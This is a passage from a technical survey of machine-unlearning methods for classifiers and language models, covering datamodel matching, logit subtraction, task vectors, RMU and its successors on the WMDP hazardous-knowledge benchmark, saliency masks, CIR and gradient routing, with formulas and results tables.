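Training a model to match a retrained model's predictions has to include the forget set. Georgiev and colleagues showed why in a linear regression with 400 weights and 100 records, 5 of them to be forgotten. Less than 0.01% of the required change in the weights lay in directions that the retained records covered. Matching predictions on the retained records alone therefore made almost no progress, while matching them on all the records converged. Combined gradient ascent and descent moved quickly towards the right answer and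 then diverged.

### Scoring with KLoM

Georgiev and colleagues also introduced a metric, the *KL divergence of margins* (KLoM). A classifier's margin on an image measures how strongly its output favours the right class over the others. The tester trains 100 models without the forget set and unlearns the set from 100 others. For each image, the tester sorts the margins into 20 bins, and KLoM is the KL divergence between the two groups' binned margins. A score of 0 is perfect, and the binning caps scores at about 12.

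An older test, U-LiRA, measures how well an attacker can tell forgotten images from ones the model never saw. A model that gives the same output for every image passes, because the attacker can't tell the two groups apart. Gradient ascent could also get a nearly perfect U-LiRA score by cutting accuracy on new images by 20%. KLoM would detect both failures, because the outputs differ from a retrained model's.

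Georgiev and colleagues tested their method on photographs in ten classes, with nine forget sets, and on a larger image task. To check the matching step, they first used the true outputs of retrained models as targets. Matching these took less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, whereas a model trained from scratch needed more than 60% of a full run to score as well on the forget set. Datamodel predictions worked nearly as well as targets. Georgiev and colleagues tuned the gradient-based baselines, including ascent and SCRUB, separately for every forget set, but these often scored worse overall than the original model with no unlearning.

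The table gives accuracy on the ten-class task, with each method at the settings that gave its best KLoM score on the forget set.

| Forget set | Gradient ascent | Descent on retain set | SCRUB | Datamodel matching | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random images | 88.3% | 88.4% | 88.3% | 89.9% | 88.5% |
| 100 related images | 88.1% | 88.5% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 88.5% |
| 500 related images | 10.9% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 89.9% | 88.5% |

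Gradient ascent on the 500 related images reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Descent on the retain set preserved accuracy but barely changed the predictions on forgotten images. Datamodel matching also missed the retrained model, ending about 1.4 points above it. Its largest errors were on retained images, perhaps because the extra training undid some of the original overfitting.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested gradient ascent, with and without descent, using the same metric and similar forget sets. Most runs either barely changed the classifier or broke it. On one set of related images, a few runs with descent worked, but they took about 25% of the computation of retraining to remove 0.2% of the data. On the hardest set, no run showed any sign of unlearning.

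The figure of 5% excludes the computation needed to build the datamodels. Training 20,000 models, each on half the data, takes about as much computation as 10,000 full training runs, although 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning. A faster attribution method, TRAK, needed a thousandth of the computation, and matching its predictions gave worse scores that still beat the older methods. A developer can reuse the datamodels for many deletion requests, but Georgiev and colleagues expect that the datamodels may need recalibrating after too many. Language models are harder because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens means predicting 5,000 times as many outputs at each position as for a classifier with ten classes.

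### Subtracting an assistant's logits

A cheaper estimate for language models comes from a second model that knows the forget set, like the reinforced model of Eldan and Russinovich. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, train a small assistant model to remember the forget set and know nothing else. With l for the original model's logits and l_a for the assistant's, the unlearned logits are

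$$l_f = l - \alpha\, l_a$$

The assistant model is trained with the ordinary training loss on the forget set, plus a term that pushes its predictions on the retain set towards a uniform distribution. Both terms have a lower bound, so the training can't diverge the way gradient ascent can.

Suppose the original model completes "Isaac Newton was a famous" with logits of 10 for "physicist", 6 for "painter" and 5 for "poet", and the assistant's logits are 8, 2 and 2. Subtracting α = 0.75 times the assistant's logits gives 4, 4.5 and 3.5. If these were the only words, the probability of "physicist" would fall from 0.98 to 0.31. For a question about Aristotle, the assistant should give every word the same logit, so the subtraction leaves the probabilities unchanged.

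Ji and colleagues built the assistant from the first 8 of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B and trained only 20 million added weights. Training took less than a third as long as NPO. The table compares the assistant's results on TOFU with those of the NPO variant that had the highest forget quality for each set. Recall is ROUGE-L on the retained questions.

| Forget set | Forget quality, assistant | Forget quality, NPO | Utility, assistant | Utility, NPO | Recall, assistant | Recall, NPO |
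|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 98.3 | 62.8 |
| 5% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 93.4 | 24.6 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 85.9 | 41.1 |

The original model's utility was also 0.62. But Ji and colleagues report each method at the epoch with the highest forget quality, and a developer without a retrained model couldn't identify that epoch.

The results also depend heavily on how the assistant's training data are prepared. In an ablation on the 10% set, forget quality was only 0.0000001 when the assistant trained on the original question-answer pairs alone. Adding paraphrases of the forgotten answers raised it to 0.51. Ji and colleagues also added false versions of the answers and trained the assistant to give uniform predictions on them, so that it learned the facts and not just the form of the answers. This raised ROUGE-L recall on the forgotten questions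 from 12.7 to 42.4, close to the retrained model's 39.8. Giving the same extra data to other methods made them worse. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that suitable paraphrases may be hard to produce for other kinds of data, and that running two models can slow every answer.

### Distilling the estimate into the weights

A developer can move such an estimate into the weights by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's predictions. If q is the estimated distribution over next tokens and p is the model's own, ordinary distillation minimises KL(q‖p). *Reverse-KL distillation* swaps the two and minimises

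$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

Reverse KL weights each token by the model's own probability for it. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the estimate is 0.001, 0.599 and 0.4, with the forgotten token first. The ordinary divergence is 0.69 and the reverse one is 2.76, mainly because of the forgotten token. Reverse KL therefore strongly penalises the model for giving probability to tokens that the estimate rules out, but it penalises the model only slightly for dropping a plausible alternative. If the model put all its probability on the second token, the reverse divergence would be only 0.51, while the ordinary one would be infinite.

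The estimate can also be a piece of text. *CiPO* (2026), a method for models that write out their reasoning, prompts the model to rewrite an answer it should forget with different facts, then uses preference optimisation to train it towards the new version. The rewritten answer keeps the model's style, which makes training more stable. But the model learns one particular falsehood, as it does when the method of Eldan and Russinovich uses a single substitute name.

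### Subtracting in weight space

The subtraction can also apply to the weights, a method Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). A *task vector* is the change in a model's weights after training on a task. Adding it to the model's weights makes the model better at the task, and subtracting it makes the model worse. For unlearning, the developer trains a copy of the model to reproduce the forget set, then subtracts the resulting task vector from the original model's weights.

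Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, add protection for the retain set and a stronger subtraction:

1. Train the original model, with weights θ_ref, further on the forget set by ordinary descent. A KL term keeps its predictions on the retain set the same. Call the result θ_mem.
2. Move the original weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{for}} = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha(\theta_{\text{ref}} - \theta_{\text{mem}})$$

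3. Optionally, repeat step 2 during training and average the new weights with earlier versions.

With a single plain gradient step and no KL term, this method is equivalent to gradient ascent, because descent subtracts η∇L_f from the weights and step 2 adds αη∇L_f to the original weights. Over many steps the two methods differ, because memorisation converges and the developer chooses α afterwards to set how far the weights move in the opposite direction. Trying five values of α took 4.7 seconds. Huang and colleagues found that their method and NPO moved the weights in similar directions, so most of the benefit probably comes from controlling how far the weights move.

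The method assumes that the model's outputs change roughly in proportion to small changes in the weights. This assumption fails if α is too large. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, forget quality rose from 0.015 at α = 0.5 to 0.063 at α = 4, then fell to 0.032 at α = 8. The averaged version scored 0.068, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and kept the model's full utility. Refusal training scored 0.054, gradient ascent 0.014, and both NPO and the plain task vector 0.007. NPO scored far higher in tests by Ji and colleagues. The gap is probably due in part to Huang and colleagues reporting the last epoch instead of the best one.

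They also tested the method on the news articles in MUSE. The table's first two columns show how much the model reproduces the forgotten articles word for word and how much it knows about them. The privacy score is based on an attack that recognises training text, and it should lie between −5 and 5.

| Model | Reproduction | Forgotten knowledge | Retained knowledge | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
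| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 |
| Plain task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | −99.8 |
| Memorise, α = 1 | 27.7 | 29.4 | 55.6 | −58.8 |
| Memorise, α = 2 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 55.2 | −32.0 |
| Memorise, α = 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 | −19.8 |
| Memorise, α = 8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.5 | 35.8 |

The plain task vector had almost no effect. Huang and colleagues' method preserved retained knowledge very well, but no value of α matched the retrained model on every measure. At α = 1 or 2, the model reproduced about as much text as the retrained model and had about as much knowledge of the articles, but the attack could still identify the forgotten articles. The privacy score reached zero only at an α between 4 and 8, where the model had lost nearly everything about the articles, including what a retrained model would have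 learned from other sources.

### Closeness to a retrained model

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, compared subtraction with ascent in small language models that had learned invented facts. Their retrained model repeated exactly the same training without the facts to be forgotten. The methods they tested included task vectors and *KL reversion*. On the forget set, KL reversion trains the model to match a copy saved before it learned the facts, and on the retain set, to keep its current predictions. ("Reversion" refers to going back to the earlier model, not to reverse KL.) Both methods ended at a KL divergence of about 2 to 4 from the retrained model, against 5 to 7 for ascent and NPO, even after Yang and Yeung had tried 32 settings for the latter. On TOFU, KL reversion ended at about 0.1 and the ascent-based methods at 0.7 to 1.2. KL reversion needs the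 saved copy, which a developer is unlikely to have for material scattered through the original training data.

These distances are measured on the same wordings used in training. When Yang and Yeung reworded the facts, models that looked close enough to the retrained model had a loss 2.82 lower on the reworded facts than models that had never learned them, which makes the facts about 17 times more probable. Between 77% and 87% of the models from KL reversion, ascent and NPO still showed knowledge of the reworded facts. Task vectors removed the facts more consistently across wordings, but they damaged the retained facts.

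### Changing the weights or filtering the output

Datamodel matching, distillation, task vectors and the method of Huang and colleagues all produce new weights. Ji and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and correct its logits as it generates text, and the formula for h(x) corrects a classifier's outputs in the same way. Anyone who obtains the weights can skip these corrections, just as they can omit an instruction to ignore the Harry Potter books.

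Tests of outputs alone can fail to distinguish suppressed knowledge from removed knowledge. Yang and Yeung took models that knew the invented facts and lowered the logits of the answers by 10. In 12 of 45 combinations of model and random seed, the suppressed model passed all their output tests, although the knowledge was intact. They note that a little more training would reveal the suppression, because the model relearns the facts instantly.

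## Losses on internal activations

The losses described so far act on the probabilities or logits that the model gives to tokens. A loss can also act on what the model computes before its output. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and its layers read and update this list in turn. The lists passed between layers are the *hidden activations*, and the model computes the logits from the list that leaves the last layer.

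Losses on internal activations suit hazardous knowledge, which can be worded in many ways. Lowering the probability of specific sentences may not change the model's answer to a question worded differently. Activations in the middle layers depend on a text's subject as well as its wording, so a loss that disturbs them may affect the answers to every question on that subject.

### A proxy for hazardous knowledge

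*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known loss of this kind, together with a test for it. The test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), consists of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. Specialists wrote questions about knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or a precursor of it, and removed anything they considered sensitive.

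The usual target is 25% accuracy, the score expected from guessing. Low scores on the public questions seem to carry over to more dangerous ones. The specialists had held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, scored similarly on those and on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

The unlearning method never trains on the questions. Its forget set consists of related research papers and documents from GitHub, so a drop in the score means that unlearning these documents also made the model worse at answering the questions. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of the forget set because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

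### Representation misdirection

Their method is *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU). Let h_t(θ) be the activation for token t at a chosen layer, and h_t(θ₀) the activation of the original model for the same token. RMU minimises

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_t(\theta) - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_t(\theta) - h_t(\theta_0)\rVert^2$$

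The developer draws the unit vector u at random before training and keeps it fixed, and c sets the length of the target cu. The forget term pulls every activation on hazardous text towards the single point cu, and the retain term keeps the activations on other text where they were. Neither term can fall below zero, and the pull weakens as an activation nears cu, so RMU has a natural stopping point that gradient ascent lacks.

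For Zephyr, Li and colleagues computed the loss at layer 7 of 32, with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. For the larger Yi-34B, they used layer 15, c = 300 and α = 350. In both models, they updated only the feed-forward weights in the chosen layer and the two before it. Training steps don't have to run the layers after the chosen one, because the loss doesn't depend on them.

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) split the forget term into two parts in *Forget What Comes Next*. If h̄ is the average activation on the forget tokens, then

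$$\operatorname{mean}\lVert h_t - cu\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar h - cu\rVert^2 + \operatorname{mean}\lVert h_t - \bar h\rVert^2$$

Suppose two tokens have the activations (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the target is (1, 3). Each activation is at a squared distance of 10 from the target, of which 9 comes from the distance between their average, (1, 0), and the target, and 1 comes from their spread around the average. RMU therefore moves the activations and makes them alike. If it succeeds completely, the later layers receive the same input for every forgotten token and can't distinguish one fact from another.

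The length of the target matters more than its direction. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject. When Li and colleagues tested its parts separately, they found that the gain came from making the activations longer, and that a random direction worked equally well. The later layers keep their old weights and have difficulty processing such long activations. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that this steering lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU works less well when the loss is applied at middle and later layers. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, adjusts c to the length of the activations on the forget set and works at most layers.

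### The results in 2024

| Model | WMDP-Bio, before and after | WMDP-Cyber, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7%, 31.2% | 44.0%, 28.2% | 58.1%, 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3%, 30.7% | 49.7%, 29.0% | 72.6%, 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8%, 34.0% | 52.0%, 30.8% | 68.2%, 67.1% |

General knowledge, shown in the MMLU column, fell by one or two points. The three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr removed less of the targeted knowledge and reduced general knowledge more. SCRUB, for example, left the biology score at 43.8% and lowered MMLU to 51.2%.

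Average accuracy over MMLU's 57 subjects understates the losses in subjects close to the forgotten material. On Yi-34B, accuracy fell from 84% to 46% in computer security and from 57% to 22% in virology, below the 25% expected from guessing. College biology and college computer science each lost about five points. The retain set was a collection of Wikipedia articles, which doesn't train the model to separate harmless virology from hazardous virology. Li and colleagues had also collected ordinary biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, because training on similar text could restore the forgotten knowledge.

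### Results since then

Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) repeated the Zephyr test in *RA2* with ten random seeds. RMU lowered the scores to 28.6% for biology and 26.6% for cybersecurity, with MMLU at 56.5%, reproducing the original result. On Qwen3-8B, a newer model, RMU reduced MMLU much more, from 72.9% to 57.3%, while lowering the biology score from 76.2% to 36.3% and the cybersecurity score from 50.7% to 25.3%.

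Other researchers got weaker results even on Zephyr. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, RMU left the biology score at 40.9% and reduced the MMLU score from 60.8% to 42.4%. That MMLU score emphasises subjects close to the forgotten ones, which probably explains part of the drop.

A method can also get a low score without changing any weights, which leaves all the knowledge in them. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) shifts Zephyr's activations while the model runs, which lowers its cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU score from 58.9% to 58.1%.

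The target of 25% is also questionable. *SHRED* (2026) searched the forget documents for distinctive words from the correct answers. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A model trained without those documents could therefore still answer many of the questions. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reviewed a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 didn't test dangerous knowledge. If a model that originally scored 58% kept that accuracy on those 20 and guessed on the others, it would score about 30%, so pushing it to 25% would mean removing harmless knowledge as well.

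### The objection to a random target

RMU's target is a random vector, unrelated to what a sensible model would compute for the same text, and this has side effects. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced it with a vector that represents truthfulness. The model still unlearned, and its score on a test of truthful answers rose, so the choice of target affects behaviour unrelated to the forget set. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls the random direction non-selective and replaces it with one built from selected features of the activations. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) changes which components of the activations the loss acts on, to make the forgetting harder to reverse.

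A more serious problem is that RMU damages harmless knowledge near the forget set. Shkabrii and colleagues measured this with 1,024 invented people, each with one of eight occupations and one of eight university subjects. A small Llama model learned both facts about everyone, then had to forget the occupations of 256 people while keeping their university subjects. RMU reduced accuracy on the occupations almost to the 12.5% expected from guessing, but accuracy on the subjects also fell, from 99% to 19%. Tuning the layer and other settings didn't prevent this drop. Because both facts concern the same people, questions about either produce similar activations, and RMU pushes them all towards the same target.

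In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues (2025) found that a single token from the forget set in an otherwise harmless question can make an unlearned model misbehave. They compare such tokens to the triggers of a backdoor attack, in which an attacker trains a model to fail whenever a certain word appears. As a remedy, they add random noise during the part of training that protects retained abilities.

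In an example from Ling and colleagues, Zephyr correctly answered after RMU that chlorophyll makes plants green. When a note before the question mentioned a biosecurity review and said that the question asked for nothing dangerous, the model's answer began "This is a saaaa".

### Pulling activations towards retained text

Ling and colleagues propose *retain-anchored attraction* (RA²), which replaces the random point with activations that the model already uses for ordinary text.

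1. Run retained text through the model and collect the activations at a chosen layer, which is layer 7 for Zephyr. From these, pick 5,000 that are spread as widely as possible. These are the *anchors*, and training keeps updating them from retained text.
2. For each token in the forget set, find the three nearest anchors. Distance here is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so only direction counts.
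3. Weight each of the three anchors by e^(−distance), scaled so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Minimise the weighted average distance to these anchors, together with a retain term like RMU's at the next layer up.

With r_j for the anchors and w_j for their weights, the forget term is the average over forget tokens of

$$\sum_{j} w_j\,\bigl(1 - \cos(h_t, r_j)\bigr)$$

If the three distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the weights are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, and the term is 0.19. Minimising the loss rotates each activation towards its neighbours among the retained ones. The loss does not depend on the activation's length, whereas RMU relies mainly on length. The later layers can still process the rotated activation, but it no longer carries the forgotten fact.

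Ling and colleagues tested this with harmless MMLU questions placed in a hazardous context. In one test, a term from the forgotten field replaced a wrong answer option. In another, a WMDP question with its answer came before the MMLU question. The table shows percentages averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Method | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MMLU, changed option | MMLU, after a WMDP question |
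|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 28.6 | 26.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | RA² | 29.8 | 29.2 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 76.2 | 50.7 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | RMU | 36.3 | 25.3 | 57.3 | 54.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | RA² | 31.0 | 25.8 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 50.6 |

On Zephyr, RMU and RA² have the same ordinary MMLU score, but the RMU model does little better than guessing on MMLU questions that follow a WMDP question. RA² recovers about half of the lost accuracy, which still leaves it well below the original model's 55.9%. On Qwen, RA² scores 9 points higher than RMU on general knowledge and also removes more biology knowledge.

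To check that the target is responsible, Ling and colleagues rotated it in steps from the anchors to the opposite direction. The models barely differed on the standard benchmarks: ordinary MMLU accuracy stayed at about 57%, and WMDP accuracy moved only between 27% and 31%. But accuracy after a WMDP question was 44.6% when the target pointed at the anchors, 28.3% at 60 degrees and 24.0% at 90 degrees.

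The results also depend on how far the activations move. Making the forget term a third stronger lowered average WMDP accuracy from 30.6% to 28.1%, close to RMU's 27.6%, but it also lowered accuracy after a WMDP question from 44.6% to 32.6%, only three points above RMU. Much of the advantage in the table therefore seems to come from forgetting slightly less. Using anchors from the whole retain set instead of the nearest few resulted in too little forgetting, with WMDP accuracy at 47.1%.

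RA² did less well on MUSE's news articles, where the model scored 49.6 on questions about the forgotten articles, against 32.3 for a retrained model. Its score on retained knowledge also fell, from 55.2 to 49.0. Ling and colleagues did not test any model with more than 8 billion weights.

### Removing only the link to the next word

Shkabrii and colleagues avoid choosing a destination at all. An activation reveals a forgotten fact only if it helps to predict the next token, so their method, PINT, minimises the statistical dependence between the two. For m positions in the forget set, the measure is

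$$\frac{1}{m^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)$$

K holds the similarity, between 0 and 1, of each pair of last-layer activations. L has a 1 for each pair of positions with the same next token and a 0 for every other pair. H subtracts the averages.

Suppose "florist" comes next at two positions and "actor" at two others. If the model has one activation before "florist" and a completely different one before "actor", the measure is 0.25. If all four activations are identical, as RMU tries to make them, it is 0. It is also 0 if each of the two activations comes once before "florist" and once before "actor", because the activations can't be used to tell which word comes next, although they still differ and can carry other information.

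PINT also brought accuracy on the occupations close to guessing in the test with invented people, and it kept accuracy on the university subjects at 97%. Shkabrii and colleagues scored the trade-off between forgetting and general ability across eight benchmarks, on a scale where 1 is ideal. PINT averaged 0.95, and the best of six other methods averaged 0.90. On a Llama model with 70 billion weights, PINT lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 53.0% to 27.6% and MMLU from 75.2% to 75.0%, but Shkabrii and colleagues didn't run RMU or any other method at that size.

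## Choosing which weights the gradient may change

Any of the losses described so far can be combined with a rule about which weights the gradient may change. RMU already does this by updating only the feed-forward weights of three hand-picked layers. Other methods use gradients to choose the weights, or reserve part of the network for unwanted material before training begins.

### Saliency masks

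A saliency mask has a 1 for every weight that unlearning may change and a 0 for every weight that has to stay as it is. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, compute the gradient of the training loss on the forget set once, at the original weights θ₀, and compare its size for each weight with a threshold τ:

$$m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \left|\partial L_f/\partial\theta_i\right| \ge \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \theta = \theta_0 + m\odot\Delta\theta$$

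Δθ is the change the unlearning loss produces, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The usual threshold is the median, so half the weights may change.

Fan and colleagues combined the mask with random labelling, which trains the classifier on wrong labels for the forgotten images and correct labels for the retained ones. They deleted a random tenth of the training photographs in a ten-class task. The table gives the four measures that Patel and Qiu later used and the average gap from the retrained model, all in percent.

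| Method | Forgotten images | Retained images | New images | Attack score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.8 | 100.0 | 94.3 | 12.9 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 99.3 | 99.5 | 94.0 | 1.7 | 4.12 |
| Random labels | 92.4 | 99.7 | 92.8 | 37.4 | 7.15 |
| Random labels with mask | 97.2 | 99.6 | 93.9 | 14.4 | 1.15 |

Nearly all of the improvement from the mask comes from the attack score. With half the images deleted, the average gap grew to 2.65, mainly because accuracy on retained images fell to 94.3%. The 0.2% gap cited in the paper's abstract matches only one of the four measures in that harder test, the accuracy on forgotten images.

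The mask also helps with image generators. Fan and colleagues used it to make Stable Diffusion, a model that draws pictures from text, forget ten kinds of object one at a time. On average, 99.8% of the pictures requested for a forgotten object did not show it. In a smaller generator, a random mask sometimes produced pure noise and worsened pictures of other objects, so it matters which weights change as well as how many.

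A large forget gradient doesn't reveal whether the retained material depends on the same weight. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, include the retain loss in the selection. They estimate how the forget loss would change if one weight were scaled slightly and the model then readjusted to minimise the retain loss. Write g_f and g_r for a weight's gradients on the forget and retain losses. The resulting score is

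$$S_i = \theta_i\,g_{f,i} - \frac1c\,g_{r,i}\,g_{f,i}$$

where c is a single number that stands in for the curvature of the retain loss. Only the weights with the largest absolute scores may change. The absolute score equals |g_f| × |θ − g_r/c|, so it is SalUn's quantity multiplied by the size the weight would have after one approximate Newton step on the retain loss. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a retain gradient of 0.04 and c = 0.1 would move to 0.1. Its score is a fifth of what it would be with no retain gradient. The choice of c is rough. Jia and colleagues used 0.000001 for TOFU and WMDP but 10,000 for the Harry Potter books, and they also searched for the best number of weights to update on each task.

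The table shows their results on Zephyr-7B, in percent.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.9 | 44.0 | 58.2 |
| Gradient difference, all weights | 33.9 | 34.8 | 44.6 |
| Gradient difference, WAGLE | 32.2 | 30.4 | 55.3 |
| NPO, all weights | 33.2 | 29.4 | 37.5 |
| NPO, WAGLE | 30.2 | 29.2 | 50.3 |

The mask recovered most of the general knowledge that the two losses had destroyed, without weakening the forgetting. RMU still did better on the same model, with similar WMDP scores and an MMLU score of 57.1%. The gains were smaller on TOFU, where average utility rose from 0.56 to 0.62 with NPO and hardly changed with gradient difference. When Jia and colleagues chose the weights with a pruning method, which is based only on what a model needs to perform well, the model trained with gradient difference kept its utility but forgot almost nothing.

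### Removing shared directions from the update

Masks treat each weight separately, but a single weight can contribute to both a fact to be forgotten and a general skill. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) change the update itself.

Suppose a weight matrix receives the activation a, and backpropagation gives the gradient g at its output. A descent step with learning rate η changes the matrix by −ηga^T. If another text produces the activation x at the same matrix, the step changes the matrix's output on that text by −ηg(a·x), so the side effect is proportional to the dot product of the two activations.

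Suppose the activation is (10, 1, 0) for "The capital of France is" and (10, 0, 1) for "The capital of Spain is", where the first entry holds what the two sentences share. The dot product of the French activation with itself is 101, and with the Spanish one it is 100, so unlearning "Paris" weakens "Madrid" almost as much. If the shared entry is set to zero when computing the update, the two products become 1 and 0. In a Llama model, Sondej and Yang found that an update against "Paris" acted against "Madrid" 84% as strongly.

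CIR finds the shared directions by principal component analysis, which lists the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It works as follows:

1. Run the forget text through the model and compute the gradients of the unlearning loss. For each feed-forward layer, store the incoming activations and the gradients at the output. The first pass through the text only collects these vectors and changes no weights.
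2. Compute the mean and the principal components of the stored activations, and do the same for the gradients.
3. On the next pass, subtract from each activation its part along the mean and along the top 24 components. For gradients, use the mean and the top 36.
4. Compute the weight update from what remains, and repeat the analysis after every pass.

With m̂ for the mean scaled to length 1 and v_i for the components, step 3 computes

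$$a' = a - (a\cdot\hat m)\,\hat m,\qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{24}(a'\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

The method assumes that a direction common to many texts is irrelevant to any one fact. Sondej and Yang expect this to hold for knowledge but not for tendencies such as deceptiveness, which may show up in many texts.

CIR works with any loss. The best one tested reduces the dot product between each feed-forward layer's output and its original output, and stops when the dot product reaches zero. Lowering the answer's logit also stopped the model from recalling the answer, but the model could still pick it out in a multiple-choice question.

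Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B by unlearning the facts behind 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP, using three short sentences per fact. They stopped CIR as soon as the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed older methods a 3% rise because those methods achieved almost nothing under the 0.1% limit. They then retrained the model on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20% to see whether hidden knowledge returned without being taught again. After this retraining, CIR had lowered biology accuracy 80 times as much as Circuit Breakers, the best older method, and cybersecurity accuracy 30 times as much.

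The factor of 80 reflects the weakness of Circuit Breakers more than the strength of CIR. Accuracy can fall by at most 100 points, so Circuit Breakers must have kept a reduction of no more than 1.25 points after the attack. CIR takes only one to three seconds of GPU time per fact, but it needs carefully written sentences about each fact. Sondej and Yang point out that protecting against real biological and cyber threats would require unlearning far more facts than WMDP contains. Unlearning a fact in English may also leave it in other languages. An ordinary update against "Paris" in English worked 54% as strongly on the German sentence but only 4% as strongly on the Portuguese one.

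Sondej and Yang explain CIR's durability by contrasting it with other methods, which damage general representations. They say that further training on related text repairs this damage and restores the forgotten facts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* argues that this idea doesn't necessarily lead to CIR. Under certain assumptions, CIR also moves the weights in directions where the loss has little curvature, so later training reverses the changes slowly. Both explanations fit the measurements.

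### Deciding during training where knowledge goes

All these methods have to find knowledge that training has already spread through the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead control where the knowledge goes while the network is learning it. At chosen points in the network, they replace an activation h with

$$\tilde h = m\odot h + (1-m)\odot \operatorname{stop}(h)$$

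where stop(h) has the same value as h but passes no gradient back. The prediction doesn't change, but where m is 0 the example can't teach the weights behind that activation anything through this path. The mask m depends on the example, so different data can train different parts of the network.

For unlearning, Cloud and colleagues add extra neurons to some layers, train the model from scratch while routing the gradients from unwanted material to those neurons, and then delete the added neurons. A short run of ordinary training on retained data repairs the damage from the deletion.

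Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic's fellows programme, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. It masks the gradients of the weights instead of those of the activations, because masking activations still lets some weights outside the removable part learn from the unwanted text. The developer assigns a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer to the removable part and follows three rules:

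| Training text | Prediction uses | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | The whole network | The removable part only |
| Labelled as harmless | Everything except the removable part | The rest of the network only |
| Unlabelled | The whole network | All weights |

After training, the developer sets the removable part to zero.

### Why unlabelled material collects there too

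Routing matters because labels are incomplete. A developer who could label every unwanted document could leave them all out of the training data. Unlabelled documents on the unwanted subject may change any weight, but much of what the model learns from them ends up in the removable part. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. They propose that training on the labelled documents creates neurons in the removable part that respond to the subject. These neurons would also be active on unlabelled documents about the subject and improve the predictions there, leaving less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

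As the derivative from gradient ascent shows, ordinary training pushes the correct token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the removable part raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, this push falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the error signal reaching the other weights shrinks with it.

Two observations support the explanation. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights in which only the word "California" was routed to one entry of the activations. After training, that entry was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which had not been routed. Absorption did not occur with DEMix, an older design in which each text uses only one of several separate modules. In that design, the module for unwanted text takes no part in predicting unlabelled text.

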